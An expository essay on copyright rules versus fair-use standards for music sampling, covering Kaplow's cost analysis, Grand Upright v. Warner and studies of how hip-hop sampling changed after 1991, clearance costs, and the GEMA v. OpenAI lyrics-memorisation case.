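# Clearance Rules and Fair-Use Standards for AI-Generated Derivative Works: Evidence from Music Sampling

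## Rules, standards and the copyright law of reuse

Copyright gives the maker of a song, text or picture control over copies and over many of the new works that others build from it. How far that control should reach is an old question in music, where hip-hop producers have built records from pieces of other records since the 1980s. Generative AI has raised the question again because its output sometimes copies or closely follows works in the training data. Lawmakers and judges can set a bright-line rule, such as a ban on any copying without a licence, or apply a flexible test that weighs the circumstances of each case.

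Two disputes, one over music sampling and one over generative AI, illustrate what courts face. The rap group N.W.A's "100 Miles and Runnin'" samples a three-note guitar riff from Funkadelic's "Get Off Your Ass and Jam", that is, it copies part of that recording into a new one. The riff runs two seconds, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The producers lowered its pitch, looped it to fill 16 beats and used the result five times. Some thirty years later, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT answered simple requests with the lyrics of well-known German songs, largely word for word. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued. *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that the Munich court upheld most of GEMA's claims in November 2025.

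A judge could decide a reuse case by asking only whether someone copied the work and whether they had a licence. Or the judge could ask how much they took, for what purpose, and how much the copying harmed the owner.

### Fixing the law before or after the act

Later work on the choice between rules and standards usually starts from the economic account in Kaplow (1992), *Rules Versus Standards*, which separates the two by timing. Under a rule, lawmakers settle the content of the law before anyone acts, for example by banning speeds above 55 miles an hour. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, they leave most of the content to a judge who looks back at what somebody did. Both laws could condemn the same drivers, but drivers could have looked up the speed limit in advance only under the rule.

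Somebody has to work out where the limit belongs, and timing decides who pays for that work. With a rule, the lawmaker pays once, in studies, hearings and drafting. A standard is cheap to enact, but afterwards everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a judge will think, often with a lawyer's help, and the parties and the court pay again whenever a dispute reaches trial. A simplified version of the comparison is:

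total cost = F + n × (c + q × d)

F is the cost of writing the law, n the number of acts it governs, c what each person spends to learn what the law requires, q the chance that an act ends in court, and d the cost of deciding the case. The figures below are invented, with q set at one in ten.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law (F) | 100 | 10 |
| Finding out what it requires, per act (c) | 1 | 3 |
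| Deciding one case in court (d) | 10 | 40 |
| Cost per act (c + q × d) | 2 | 7 |
| Total for 5 acts | 110 | 45 |
| Total for 100 acts | 300 | 710 |

The rule and the standard cost the same at 18 acts. Below that number the standard is cheaper, and above it the rule is, because the lawmaker's cost of writing the rule is spread over more people. Rules therefore suit frequent conduct, but only if the acts are similar. Suppose the hundred acts fall into 20 dissimilar kinds of five acts each, and lawmakers must study each kind separately at a cost of 100. The rules then cost 2,000 to write and 200 to apply, while the standard still costs 710. Rare and varied conduct is better left to a judge, who looks only at the cases that arise.

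Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to learn what the law requires, and so to act on it, when finding out is cheap. When it is expensive, some will guess, and a cautious guesser may abandon a project that a court would have allowed.

Critics of rules usually object that they fit badly. A rule is over-inclusive when it catches harmless acts and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones. If the rule in the table wrongly forbids ten of the hundred acts, and each would have been worth 50 to somebody, the rule's total cost rises from 300 to 800 and the standard becomes cheaper, assuming, generously, that judges get those ten right. But Kaplow traced the misfit to simplicity, and a rule need not be simple. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), an encyclopedia entry, again separates how finely the law distinguishes between kinds of conduct from when lawmakers supply the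 detail. A long rule with many exceptions can fit closely, but it costs more to write and read.

In practice, precedent blurs the distinction between rules and standards, because once a court has decided a case under a standard, the next person with the same facts has something close to a rule.

### Permission rules and safe harbours

The formula includes what people spend on learning the law but not what they spend on obeying it, and that spending varies with the bright-line rule the lawmaker chooses.

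A permission rule forbids any reuse without a licence. In the N.W.A case, Judge Ralph Guy of the Sixth Circuit, one of the US federal courts of appeals, wrote, "Get a license or do not sample." Charles Cronin, who comments on music copyright cases, compares the judge's tone to that of the 1991 opinion in *Grand Upright v. Warner*, an early ruling against an unlicensed sample. A musician can quickly learn what such a rule requires, but may then spend months finding the owners and agreeing on a price, or be refused a licence.

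A safe harbour permits reuse below a stated limit, such as three seconds of sound. The law is just as easy to know here, and staying within it costs nothing. US law has no such limit, though some musicians believe it does. The U.S. Copyright Office's handout for musicians, *Sampling, Interpolations, Beat Stores and More*, labels as fiction the belief that a sample of seven seconds or less is always lawful, because no fixed percentage or amount is free to take. Willey (2014) argued for changing the law so that musicians could use samples without clearance. Clearance means getting and paying for permission from the owners of the recording and of the composition before release, a process Willey thought had become too cumbersome and expensive for most musicians.

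A permission rule is over-inclusive because it covers even a half-second of drum noise that no listener would miss, while a safe harbour with a time limit is under-inclusive because it can allow someone to copy the most valuable two seconds of a song. An argument that "bright lines" help or harm musicians therefore means little unless we know which rule is meant.

A lawmaker can also remove the owner's veto but still require payment. US law has long done this for cover versions. Anyone who meets the legal conditions may re-record a published song at a rate set by law, and the songwriter normally cannot refuse. In *Adapting Copyright for the Mashup Generation* (2016), Menell proposed extending that arrangement to mashups, tracks that combine pieces of several recordings. He argued that the cost of clearance and the vagueness of fair use, the main US defence for unlicensed copying, had driven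 the genre underground, and that major labels had mostly avoided signing its artists. He relied more on his knowledge of the scene than on measurement, and he conceded that the genre's influence is hard to quantify. Still, his explanation is plausible, because a label unwilling to risk a lawsuit will ask for a licence or drop the track. A standard can therefore affect cautious companies much as a permission rule would.

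### Two copyrights in one song

A recorded song usually carries two copyrights. One covers the musical work, which is the composition and its lyrics. The other covers the sound recording, which is the particular performance fixed in a file or on a disc. The two copyrights often have different owners, typically a music publisher and a record label.

A single song can require permission from more than one rights holder, as Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road" did. A producer, YoungKio, sampled the banjo and other instruments from "34 Ghosts IV" by Nine Inch Nails, built a beat from them and offered it in an online store. Lil Nas X licensed the beat for $30 and added his own words. When the song exceeded the terms of that agreement, he had to renegotiate with YoungKio, and he also needed a licence from Nine Inch Nails for the sample in the beat. Sampling a recording normally uses the underlying composition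 as well, so it may require permission from the owners of both.

Interpolation means replaying part of an older song, as Ariana Grande did with "My Favorite Things" in "7 Rings". It copies none of the old recording, so the musician needs a licence only for the composition.

Two of the copyright owner's rights matter most for reuse. *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work and to prepare "derivative works" based on it, such as a translation, a film version or a remix. Lawyers often call the second the adaptation right. For sound recordings, *17 USC 114* limits both rights to the actual sounds on the recording, so a band that imitates a record note for note does not infringe the recording copyright if it makes all the sounds itself. It is less clear whether the same is true of a music generator that imitates a record,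 since the software may have learned from the record itself.

### How much copying is too much

To prove infringement, a copyright owner must show both copying and substantial similarity, meaning that the new work takes enough of the old one's protected expression to infringe. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not ideas, styles or common materials. Nobody owns a scale, a chord or an arpeggio, so any guitarist may play the dominant seventh sharp ninth chord that Jimi Hendrix made famous.

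De minimis copying, at the bottom of the range, is too slight for the law to treat as infringement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gave the usual test in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016): a use is de minimis only if the average audience would not recognise the appropriation. The court relied on its earlier decision in *Newton v. Diamond*, in which the Beastie Boys had used a six-second sample of a piece for flute and voice. The sample contained three sung notes over a held one and was repeated more than forty times in their song. The case concerned only the composition, and the composer lost because an average listener would not have discerned his hand as a composer. For a composition, judges compare the notes as written and ignore everything particular to the performance, whereas for a recording they compare how the musicians played them. US appeals courts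 disagree on whether a de minimis exception exists for recordings at all.

This is a standard in Kaplow's sense, though a fairly simple one. The outcome depends on a single question about listeners, which has no official answer until a judge or jury has heard both songs.

Fair use is much more open. It is the US defence for copying that would otherwise infringe, and courts weigh at least four factors:

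- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the original work
- the amount taken and its importance to the original
- the effect on the market for the original or on its value

The leading case, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), concerns a crude rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" that 2 Live Crew released in 1989 after the publisher, Acuff-Rose, had refused permission. A trial judge found fair use, but the court of appeals reversed, finding that the song was commercial and borrowed too much. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that commercial character is only one of several factors and that the court of appeals had paid too little attention to what a parody needs to borrow.

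Justice Souter first considered the purpose of the use, asking whether the new work merely replaces the original or is "transformative", meaning that it alters the original with new expression, meaning or message. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official summary, the more transformative a work is, the less factors such as commercialism count against it. The nature of the original helped little, because parodists nearly always copy famous creative works. As for the amount used, 2 Live Crew had taken the opening bass riff and first line, arguably the heart of the song, but a parody has to call its target to mind, and the rest of the lyrics departed from the original. On market effect, the Court held that copyright recognises the harm done by a substitute, but not the harm done by a parody that kills demand through ridicule. The Court sent the case back partly because it had no evidence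 on whether the song had damaged the market for a non-parodic rap version. According to press reports, the parties later settled and 2 Live Crew took a licence.

Souter explicitly rejected bright-line rules for fair use. As one would expect from Kaplow's analysis, the drawback was that 2 Live Crew did not learn what the law was until nearly five years after releasing the song, and then only in part.

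CALI's *Fair Use*, a casebook chapter for law students, describes *Campbell* as the Supreme Court's last decision on fair use for nearly thirty years. The Court returned to the subject in 2021, in a software case, and again in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), which concerned Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince and the photograph he had worked from. The justices reasoned that most copying adds something new, so if novelty alone made a use fair, copyright owners would lose their right to license adaptations. The Court treated transformation as a matter of degree, which gave later defendants less to rely on than *Campbell* had seemed to offer.

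### What a model copies, and when

An AI company may copy a work at more than one point, and a court can judge each point separately. In the ChatGPT case, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports, the Munich judges found that copying lyrics to prepare the training data fell within an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The exception did not cover the lyrics' presence in the trained model or their delivery to a user. *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, by the law firm CMS, calls storage in the model's parameters "memorisation" and output in response to a prompt "regurgitation". Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending on appeal at Munich's higher regional court.

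Either the training of a model or its outputs can be lawful when the other is not. A company might train lawfully on licensed songs and still sell a product that reproduces their lyrics for people who have no right to them. It might also train on pirated files and release a model that never repeats a line. Music sampling resembles the outputs, because a sample reaches the public inside a new work and listeners can compare that work with the original. Copies made for training stay on the company's machines, and the sampling cases involve nothing closely similar.

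Outputs differ in how closely they follow a source. A memorised output repeats training material word for word or nearly so, as ChatGPT did with the German lyrics. The reproduction right covers such an output, and software can often find it by matching strings of text or sound. A closely adapted output changes some details but keeps protected expression, for example by swapping a few words in a verse or moving a known melody to a new key. The adaptation right applies to it, and disputes turn on substantial similarity and fair use, which a simple matching program cannot settle. Both are derivative outputs because they take protected expression from an existing work.

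An output that shares only a style with earlier music takes no protected expression from it. If someone asks for a funk track in the manner of Funkadelic and gets new notes, words and sounds, copyright gives the band no claim against the track, even if the influence is obvious. The line between imitating a style and closely adapting a work is often hard to draw, and musicians were suing one another over it well before AI could generate songs.

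## Grand Upright v. Warner (1991) and what changed in hip-hop sampling

Grand Upright v. Warner (1991) was the first American lawsuit over digital sampling to end in a judge's ruling. Earlier disputes, including one between the pop group the Turtles and the rap trio De La Soul, had ended in private settlements, so producers and labels had no ruling to go by. The case concerned "Alone Again", a 1991 track in which the New York rapper Biz Markie looped the piano introduction of Gilbert O'Sullivan's 1972 hit "Alone Again (Naturally)" and sang three words of its lyric.

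### The request, the release and the recall

In late July 1991 a lawyer for Markie sent a tape to O'Sullivan's brother Terry, who handled the singer's American affairs, and asked for consent. Terry had not agreed when Markie's label, Cold Chillin', released the album *I Need a Haircut* through Warner Bros. in late August. According to Robert Christgau's January 1992 Village Voice column, *Adventures in Information Capitalism*, the label assumed he was playing hard to get. But the brothers cared about more than the fee. Terry told Christgau that the song and the word "humorous" did not belong together, and Gilbert testified that he wanted to protect the song's reputation.

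O'Sullivan's publishing company, Grand Upright Music, sued in November. Warner stopped shipping the album on 26 November under a temporary court order, after nearly 200,000 copies had gone out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Songwriter Wins Large Settlement in Rap Suit* (1992). On 17 December Judge Kevin Thomas Duffy of the federal district court in Manhattan granted an injunction. He also referred the defendants to federal prosecutors for a crime that carried up to five years in prison, but the prosecutors never pursued it. The parties settled on confidential terms before the end of the month. Warner agreed to leave the song off new pressings and placed an advertisement in Billboard telling shops to return unsold copies or risk civil and criminal consequences.

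### An opinion without a test

Duffy's short opinion, reproduced in full in Open Casebook's *Music Sampling Grand Upright Music v. Warner Brothers Music (1991)*, opens with the biblical commandment against stealing. Because the defendants had admitted using three words of the song and part of the recording, Duffy concluded that the only question left was who owned the copyrights. He relied on the ownership documents, O'Sullivan's testimony and, above all, the defendants' request for a licence, reasoning that nobody offers to pay for material unless someone holds a valid copyright. He dismissed the argument that other rap acts did the same thing.

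The judge skipped most of the usual copyright analysis. He did not ask whether the new song was substantially similar to the old one, whether the copying was too slight to matter (de minimis), or whether it was fair use, and he did not distinguish the composition from the recording. This was partly because Markie's lawyer raised neither a fair-use nor a de minimis defence, as McLeish (2020) points out in her doctoral thesis, *All Samples Cleared!* She thinks both were good arguments, though she accepts that a judge who weighed fair use might still have ruled against Markie.

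A de minimis defence would probably have failed. The Los Angeles Times put the sample at 20 seconds and counted it among those an average listener could easily identify. The Ninth Circuit later used recognition by an average audience as its test. The strength of a fair-use defence depends on whether the track is heard as a parody. McLeish thinks it could pass as a send-up of O'Sullivan. Christgau heard a sad homage from one musical loner to another, which would have a weaker claim than a parody to borrow from its source. Another judge, applying a proper test, might well have stopped the album too, but would have had to explain what was wrong with this sample, and producers could have used the explanation to judge shorter ones. They could learn nothing from Duffy's opinion about a single drum hit or half a second of brass. The writer Mark Kemp calls the ruling forceful but vague, because Duffy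 never said how much sampling the law would allow.

Music lawyers noticed at once that the ruling left open whether the sample infringed. Ken Anderson, who argued that many samples were fair use, told Christgau that Duffy had never decided the question because Markie's side had conceded it by asking for clearance. Stu Levy, Markie's new lawyer, said everyone was waiting for a case on when an artist has to ask permission, and that people settled because they feared how a court would rule.

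*Grand Upright* did not bind other courts because it was a district judge's opinion, and nobody appealed it. In 1993, Harold Ackerman, a federal judge in New Jersey, still used substantial similarity to decide a sampling dispute. According to case notes published by GW Law, he cited *Grand Upright* when he rejected the defendants' argument that the two songs had to be similar overall. Two years after the ruling, the law on samples was still a standard rather than a fixed rule.

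### How the labels made a rule of it

Warner lost sales of a whole album over one 20-second loop. The potential loss depended on the album's value and hardly at all on the sample's length, so a cautious record company had reason to clear slight samples as well as obvious ones, even if no court had set a rule requiring permission.

Much of this caution predated the ruling. Duffy noted that Warner had a department for obtaining clearances. Christgau, writing five weeks after the decision, described a working system in which labels hired specialists who knew the main copyright owners. Paul Katz, the legal chief at Jive Records, dated his company's change of attitude to a 1986 claim over a very small sample on a DJ Jazzy Jeff record. By 1992 a Jive lawyer was examining samples while the artist was still recording.

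Labels became stricter after the ruling. In November 1992, Billboard reported that several major companies had adopted "ultrasafe" clearance procedures (cited in McLeish). Mariana Brandão Saúde's master's thesis, *All Samples Cleared!* (2020), describes the contract terms that some labels used. An artist had to clear every sample and supply a second version of the song without samples. A label could reject a song with an uncleared sample as "unsatisfactory", and if the artist broke the terms, the label could end the contract and ask for its advance back. These terms shifted the risk from the company to the musician, who usually had less money and fewer lawyers.

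The case became known as a catastrophe for hip-hop only later. McLeish found that press reaction in 1991 and 1992 was mixed. Dan Charnas of Def American Records warned that the courts would kill hip-hop, while Mark Volman of the Turtles welcomed the decision and called sampling theft. After 2000, scholars began to describe the ruling as a disaster, often citing one another. The media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan wrote in 2001 that playful, transgressive sampling had died, but McLeish points out that he cited no songs or artists from the later 1990s. Mentions of the case in print peaked in 2005, when an appeals court discussed it in its ruling on the N.W.A sample.

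### Fewer samples in each song

To measure how the music changed, Sewell (2014), in *How Copyright Affected the Musical Style and Critical Reception of Sample‐Based Hip‐Hop*, counted samples on records that five acclaimed groups made before and after 1991: Salt-N-Pepa, A Tribe Called Quest, Public Enemy, De La Soul and the Beastie Boys. She used a classification from her 2013 dissertation, which sorts samples by their role in a song. Structural samples repeat throughout the song and make up the groove. Surface samples decorate or interrupt it, such as a blast of brass once a bar or a drum fill at the start. Lyric samples contain recognisable words.

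The groups sampled much less in the early 1990s than at their peak, and surface samples became very rare. According to Saúde's summary of the results, the groups also began looping a single record instead of building grooves from several at once, and they began sampling their own earlier songs, which carried little legal risk. Sewell describes the musicians as adapting and calls the outcome neither positive nor negative in itself.

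McLeish (2023), in *Hip-hop sampling aesthetics and the legacy of Grand Upright v. Warner*, objected that these groups were exceptions, since all of them except Salt-N-Pepa had sampled more than their contemporaries. She instead studied 307 songs from three Billboard charts, about 50 for each year from 1988 to 1993, and included pop-rap acts such as MC Hammer and Vanilla Ice, whom historians of hip-hop tend to skip. She identified the samples with WhoSampled, a user-compiled database, and checked the entries against her own listening and against album notes.

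Sewell also counted a groove built from several records as a single aggregate sample, while McLeish counted every source. Tone Loc's "Funky Cold Medina" combines a cowbell from the Rolling Stones, drums from the Gap Band, a full-band passage from Foreigner and a guitar from Kiss, so McLeish counts four samples where Sewell would count one. This explains why McLeish's average is higher in most years even though Sewell chose groups known for heavy sampling.

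| Year | Samples per song (Sewell) | Samples per song (McLeish) | Surface samples as share of all samples (McLeish) | Songs with no samples (McLeish) | Songs with an interpolation (McLeish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1.7 | 3.22 | 20.34% | 14.55% | 45.45% |
| 1989 | 4.1 | 3.88 | 20.44% | 10.87% | 39.13% |
| 1990 | 4.0 | 4.45 | 25.84% | 10.64% | 38.30% |
| 1991 | 2.7 | 4.31 | 19.81% | 10.00% | 42.86% |
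| 1992 | 2.5 | 3.16 | 18.03% | 13.79% | 37.93% |
| 1993 | 1.9 | 2.54 | 7.38% | 6.25% | 60.42% |

Sewell's average peaked in 1989 and McLeish's in 1990. By 1993 the first had fallen by more than half and the second by 43%.

The change was uneven, with the highest sample counts falling while songs with one or two samples stayed about as common as before. The densest song in McLeish's collection is Public Enemy's "Night of the Living Baseheads" (1988), with at least 23 samples. The highest count was 17 in 1990, for N.W.A's "100 Miles and Runnin'", then 14 in 1991, 11 in 1992 and 7 in 1993. McLeish stresses that no song released after the ruling has more than 15 samples, but the same is true of songs from 1991, nearly all of which must have come out before Duffy ruled in mid-December.

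Producers also kept sampling. In 1993, only three songs on that year's list (6.25%) contained no samples, a lower share than in any earlier year. Three songs is a small number, but a collapse in sampling would have raised the share sharply.

Watson (2024), in *Copyright and the Production of Hip Hop Music*, found the same pattern in a dataset he built himself. Sampling fell significantly after the 1991 decision, and nearly all of the fall was in the number of samples per song among songs that used any (the intensive margin). The share of songs that sampled at all (the extensive margin) hardly changed. In McLeish's figures, the share of songs with at least one sample rose from 89% in 1990 to 94% in 1993, while the average number of samples in those songs fell from about 5.0 to 2.7.

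Watson also found that the fall was largest for the most prominent artists. That fits the legal explanation, because a hit record is more worth suing over and a well-known act has more to lose. Producers drew on a less diverse range of music afterwards, he found, though another cause may have contributed. McLeish argues that hip-hop was settling on a canon of favourite sources in these years, helped by *Ultimate Breaks and Beats*, a compilation series of popular drum passages for producers.

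### Why the small samples went first

Under the labels' practice, a one-second horn blast needed the same permissions as a loop that ran through the whole song, usually one for the recording and one for the composition. In a hypothetical example, a track with two samples might need four permissions, and a track with 23 might need 46. If each owner agreed 95% of the time, independently of the others, the first track's producer would get every permission 81% of the time, and the second's 9% of the time. A producer can drop a sample when its owner refuses, but a dense collage made under these conditions rarely comes out as planned.

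If permissions worked this way, producers would keep the samples that did the most work and drop the ones that were merely nice to have. McLeish's results fit that prediction closely. Multiplying her averages by the shares of each type gives the number of samples per song:

| Type of sample | 1990 | 1993 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1.96 | 1.50 | −0.46 |
| Lyric | 1.34 | 0.85 | −0.49 |
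| Surface | 1.15 | 0.19 | −0.96 |

Surface samples were the least common type in 1990, yet they account for half of the total fall. For the structural samples that remained, producers increasingly chose full-band passages, which listeners recognise more easily than a bare drum beat. For lyric samples, they favoured phrases that could repeat throughout the song. Snoop Doggy Dogg's "Who Am I? (What's My Name?)" (1993), produced by Dr. Dre, has only two samples, one of which is the singer George Clinton saying "the bomb!" over and over.

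The effect on artists depended on how they had worked before. Public Enemy went from at least 23 samples in "Night of the Living Baseheads" to four in "I Stand Accused" (1994), none of them surface samples. DJ Jazzy Jeff & the Fresh Prince went from two samples in "Parents Just Don't Understand" (1988) to one in "I'm Looking for the One" (1993). Pop-rap had never depended on collage, so its producers had little to give up. Sewell's choice of groups therefore made the change look more general than it was, though her results are good evidence about the kind of music those groups made.

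### Replaying instead of copying

Producers could also avoid paying to use a recording by replaying part of the song, which is called interpolation. In McLeish's collection, the average number of interpolations per song more than doubled, from 0.55 in 1991 to 1.21 in 1993, and the share of songs with at least one reached 60%. "What's My Name?" has seven, and takes the melody and rhythm of its hook from Clinton's "Atomic Dog".

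The timing of the rise in interpolation does not quite fit a direct response to *Grand Upright*. In 1992, the first full year after the ruling, 38% of songs had an interpolation, the lowest share in the six years. The share jumped in 1993, after Dr. Dre released *The Chronic* in December 1992. That album made a hit of G-funk, a slower and smoother kind of gangsta rap built on synthesisers and replayed 1970s funk, and other producers copied it. Dre saved on recording licences by replaying parts, but he also liked the control it gave him over each instrument. McLeish therefore treats interpolation as one of several responses to scarcer samples, and notes that it soon became attractive for its own sake.

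Madeleine Smith, a clearance specialist in Los Angeles, told Christgau that labels expected rappers to clear a borrowed riff even when a live musician replayed it. Christgau contrasted this with the practice of rock guitarists, who had long worked pieces of "Johnny B. Goode" into their own songs.

### A chart study that found no effect

Saúde reached a different result. She took the top 50 songs from Billboard's hip-hop, rap and R&B chart in four weeks of each year from 1990 to 1993 and looked up all 800 entries on WhoSampled. The eight charts up to the ruling averaged 48.25 samples each, and the eight after it averaged 63.4. The share of samples that were interpolations rose from 18.8% to 25.6%.

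Saúde used an interrupted time series, fitting a trend to the period before the ruling, projecting it forward and checking whether later observations departed from it. Her line for 1990 and 1991 starts at 38.8 samples per chart and rises by 2.1 with each new chart. Extended over the next eight charts, it averages about 65, close to the 63.4 she observed. The same projection for interpolations gives 25.9%, against an observed 25.6%. Neither series departed from its earlier path by a statistically significant amount, so she rejected the hypotheses that the ruling had reduced sampling and increased interpolation.

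Saúde's totals and McLeish's averages measure different things. Saúde's chart includes R&B, where many songs had no samples, so she found about one sample per song where McLeish found three or four. The total for such a chart can rise even if each rap song uses fewer samples. For example, a chart with ten rap songs of four samples each and 40 ballads with none has 40 samples, while a later chart with 20 rap songs averaging 2.5 samples each has 50. This may have happened here, since Saúde found about seven more songs with samples per chart in the later period.

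Her totals also include interpolations. Subtracting them using her average percentages leaves roughly 39 direct samples per chart before the ruling and 47 after it, so interpolations account for nearly half of the apparent rise in sampling.

Missing data may account for some of the rest. Saúde found no sample information for an average of 15.75 songs per chart in the earlier period and 11.4 in the later one. If the additional 4.35 songs documented per chart had two samples each, they would add about nine samples to the later total, more than half of the increase. She raises this possibility but cannot test it.

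WhoSampled has other weaknesses that also affect McLeish's counts, though she corrected many entries by ear. Moderators check submissions, but users can submit only the samples they recognise. Entries are more reliable for direct samples than for interpolations, because a copied recording keeps its own sound, while two songs may share a bass line by coincidence. The database also does not record whether anyone licensed a sample. These gaps matter after 1991, when producers had more reason to disguise small samples or leave them out of the credits. Christgau suspected that most rap drum tracks still drew on other people's percussion, though lawyers denied it. Some of the surface samples that seem to disappear may only have become harder to recognise.

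Finally, Saúde's study covers only eight charts on each side of the ruling, and the totals varied so widely between charts that only a large change could have stood out. Even the upward trend she projected forward was not statistically significant. The songs on the charts in early 1992 also came largely from 1991 recording sessions. Her results are weak evidence against an effect, and she says the dataset is too short for firm conclusions. The study still makes it hard to argue that the ruling drove samples off the charts.

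### How much of the change came from the law

The decline in sampling began before Duffy ruled. Sewell's average fell from 4.0 in 1990 to 2.7 in 1991. Chuck D of Public Enemy said in a 2004 interview that the group had to change its whole style by 1991 because defending a claim cost too much. McLeish takes him to be talking about *Grand Upright*, but she also hears the new style on *Apocalypse 91*, which the group released before the decision. If Chuck D is right, copyright did change Public Enemy's music, but through the claims and settlements of the late 1980s. That is plausible, because the groups that sampled most faced the greatest legal risk and would have changed first.

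In McLeish's broader set of songs, by contrast, the average barely changed in 1991 and then fell by 27% in 1992. G-funk cannot explain much of that fall, since *The Chronic* did not appear until December. Changing tastes may have played some part, because gangsta rap was already growing and a 1990 track by Dr. Dre had featured the whistling synthesiser that became a mark of G-funk. Still, the drop across the charts in the first year after the ruling, when Billboard was reporting stricter clearance at the labels, is the best evidence that the decision itself mattered.

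The causes of the 1993 changes are harder to identify. Producers who copied Dr. Dre wanted a smooth sound with few interruptions, so they would have used fewer surface samples and more replayed parts regardless of the law. But the cost of clearance had helped to make that style attractive. McLeish calls the ruling an important cause but does not claim it was the only one. She, Sewell and Saúde all compare hip-hop with its own past, not with similar music unaffected by the lawsuits, so none of them can separate the effect of legal pressure from that of changing taste.

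The strongest evidence for a legal effect concerns the number and kind of samples in a song. Requiring permission for each sample should reduce the number per song while leaving the main loop in place, and both McLeish and Watson found that pattern. But the requirement came from litigation as a whole and from the labels' response to it. Duffy's opinion added to the pressure by showing the worst that could happen, which was a recalled album and a referral to prosecutors. How much that pressure affected a particular musician depended on what the copyright owners charged and whether the musician had a label to pay them.

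## What sample clearance costs and who can pay it

American law sets a price for a cover version but not for a sample. According to Norek's *You Can't Sing Without the Bling* (2004), musicians who re-recorded a released song in the early 2000s owed its publisher eight cents a copy, or a little more for a long track. Musicians who want to sample have to negotiate with the owners, who can ask for any amount or refuse. According to Symphonic's *What Is Sample Clearance* (2026), a music distributor's guide, the cost depends on the sample, the owners and the use. The cost usually combines an upfront fee, a share of the income from the new recording and part-ownership of the new composition.

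### From the first request to the signed licence

A musician, or more often a lawyer or clearance agent, starts by finding the owners. This can be slow for an old or obscure record, because many labels and publishers have sold their rights. Willey (2014), in *A Call For Change in Copyright Law*, points out that it is also hard to get proof that a company owns the whole song, so another publisher may turn up later. Another guide from the distributor Symphonic mentions songwriters who published their own work and have since died or disappeared.

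The musician then needs permission from both the label and the publisher, and asks each separately. Danny Rubin, who runs a clearance firm, says most owners want to hear the new song before they answer. This is awkward because a refusal does more harm once the track is finished and the sample is harder to drop. Replies can take weeks or months.

If both owners are willing, the talks usually cover an advance, a royalty and a share of ownership. Some owners deduct the advance, which is paid up front, from later royalties, while others collect full royalties on top of it. The royalty is normally the label's share of what the new recording earns. The publisher usually wants a share of the new composition, and so of what the composition earns for as long as the copyright lasts. Menell lists factors that affect the price, including the length of the sample, whether it comes from the chorus or the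 background, how famous each artist is and whether the new lyrics might offend.

Finally, somebody has to draw up deal memos, credits and licences, and their wording can matter years later. *Creative License* (McLeod and DiCola, 2011), a book about sampling, describes a man who controls a much-sampled catalogue and licenses samples for albums only. When a film or advertisement uses a song containing one of those samples, he demands another payment from a company that thought it already had the rights.

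### What an agent charges

DMG Clearances, which Deborah Mannis-Gardner founded in 1996, works for stars such as Drake and Kendrick Lamar, according to Okayplayer's *The "Queen of Music Clearance" Deborah Mannis-Gardner Talks About the Obstacles*. The price list in DMG's *Sample Services*, last updated in March 2025, splits the agency's fee into two stages. Stage one costs $350 for the publishing side and $350 for the recording side, and covers research, requests and negotiation until the owners quote their terms. Stage two costs $500 per side and covers the paperwork and payments. Clearing both sides of one sample therefore costs $1,700 in agency fees, on top of what the owners charge. DMG takes payment before each stage begins, so a musician whose request fails has still spent $700.

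The licence is an additional cost. According to Fordham IPLJ's *If We Want Good Music We Need to Let People Sample Freely* (2023), clearance costs between $4,000 and $20,000 a sample plus a share of royalties. Other estimates are similar. Symphonic expects a fee of $2,000 to $10,000 for the recording, with a royalty of 3% to 10%. An adviser told DJBooth (2020) that recording fees can reach $10,000 and that some publishers want an advance of $1,000 to $3,000, which they never deduct from royalties. These figures are rules of thumb from people who know the trade, not a survey of contracts, but they are good enough for a rough calculation. The calculation assumes that DMG charges once per side for each sample and that every owner agrees.

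| Samples in the song | Agency fees | Licences at $4,000 each | Licences at $20,000 each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,700 | $4,000 | $20,000 | $5,700 to $21,700 |
| 5 | $8,500 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $28,500 to $108,500 |
| 20 | $34,000 | $80,000 | $400,000 | $114,000 to $434,000 |

The agency fees alone for Public Enemy's "Night of the Living Baseheads", which has 23 or more samples, would come to at least $39,100. A producer who replays a part instead of sampling it needs to clear only the publishing side, for an agency fee of $850. These figures exclude royalties and any share of the composition.

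Clearing a sample late costs more. For stage one, DMG charges $550 a side if the song is already out, up from $350, and $750 a side for a rushed request. A musician who has already received a claim pays $1,500 per song for each stage.

Some musicians will compare these sums with the cost of getting caught. For a registered work, a US court can award between $750 and $30,000 in damages without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. The lowest award for one sample, covering both copyrights, is $1,500, which is less than DMG's fee. The court can also stop the release, and the musician would need a lawyer. Someone who expects to sell a few hundred copies may still reasonably decide to release the song without clearance and hope nobody notices, but a label with a whole album at stake can't take that chance.

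### Two albums at modern prices

McLeod and DiCola interviewed more than 100 musicians, lawyers, executives and other experts, many of them between 2005 and 2008. To show what heavy sampling would cost, they updated a price chart by Whitney Broussard, a lawyer who negotiates sample licences, which Menell reprints. Each cell below gives the price for the recording, then the price for the composition. A percentage means a share of the new song.

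| Fame of the sampled work | Small use | Moderate use | Extensive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | up to $500; nothing | $2,500 or 1¢ a copy; $4,000 or 10% | $5,000 or 2.5¢ a copy; 25% |
| Medium | $2,500 or 1¢ a copy; $4,000 or 10% | $5,000 or 2.5¢ a copy; 25% | $15,000 or 5¢ a copy; 40% |
| High | $5,000 or 2.5¢ a copy; 25% | $15,000 or 5¢ a copy; 40% | $25,000 or 10¢ a copy; 50% or co-ownership |

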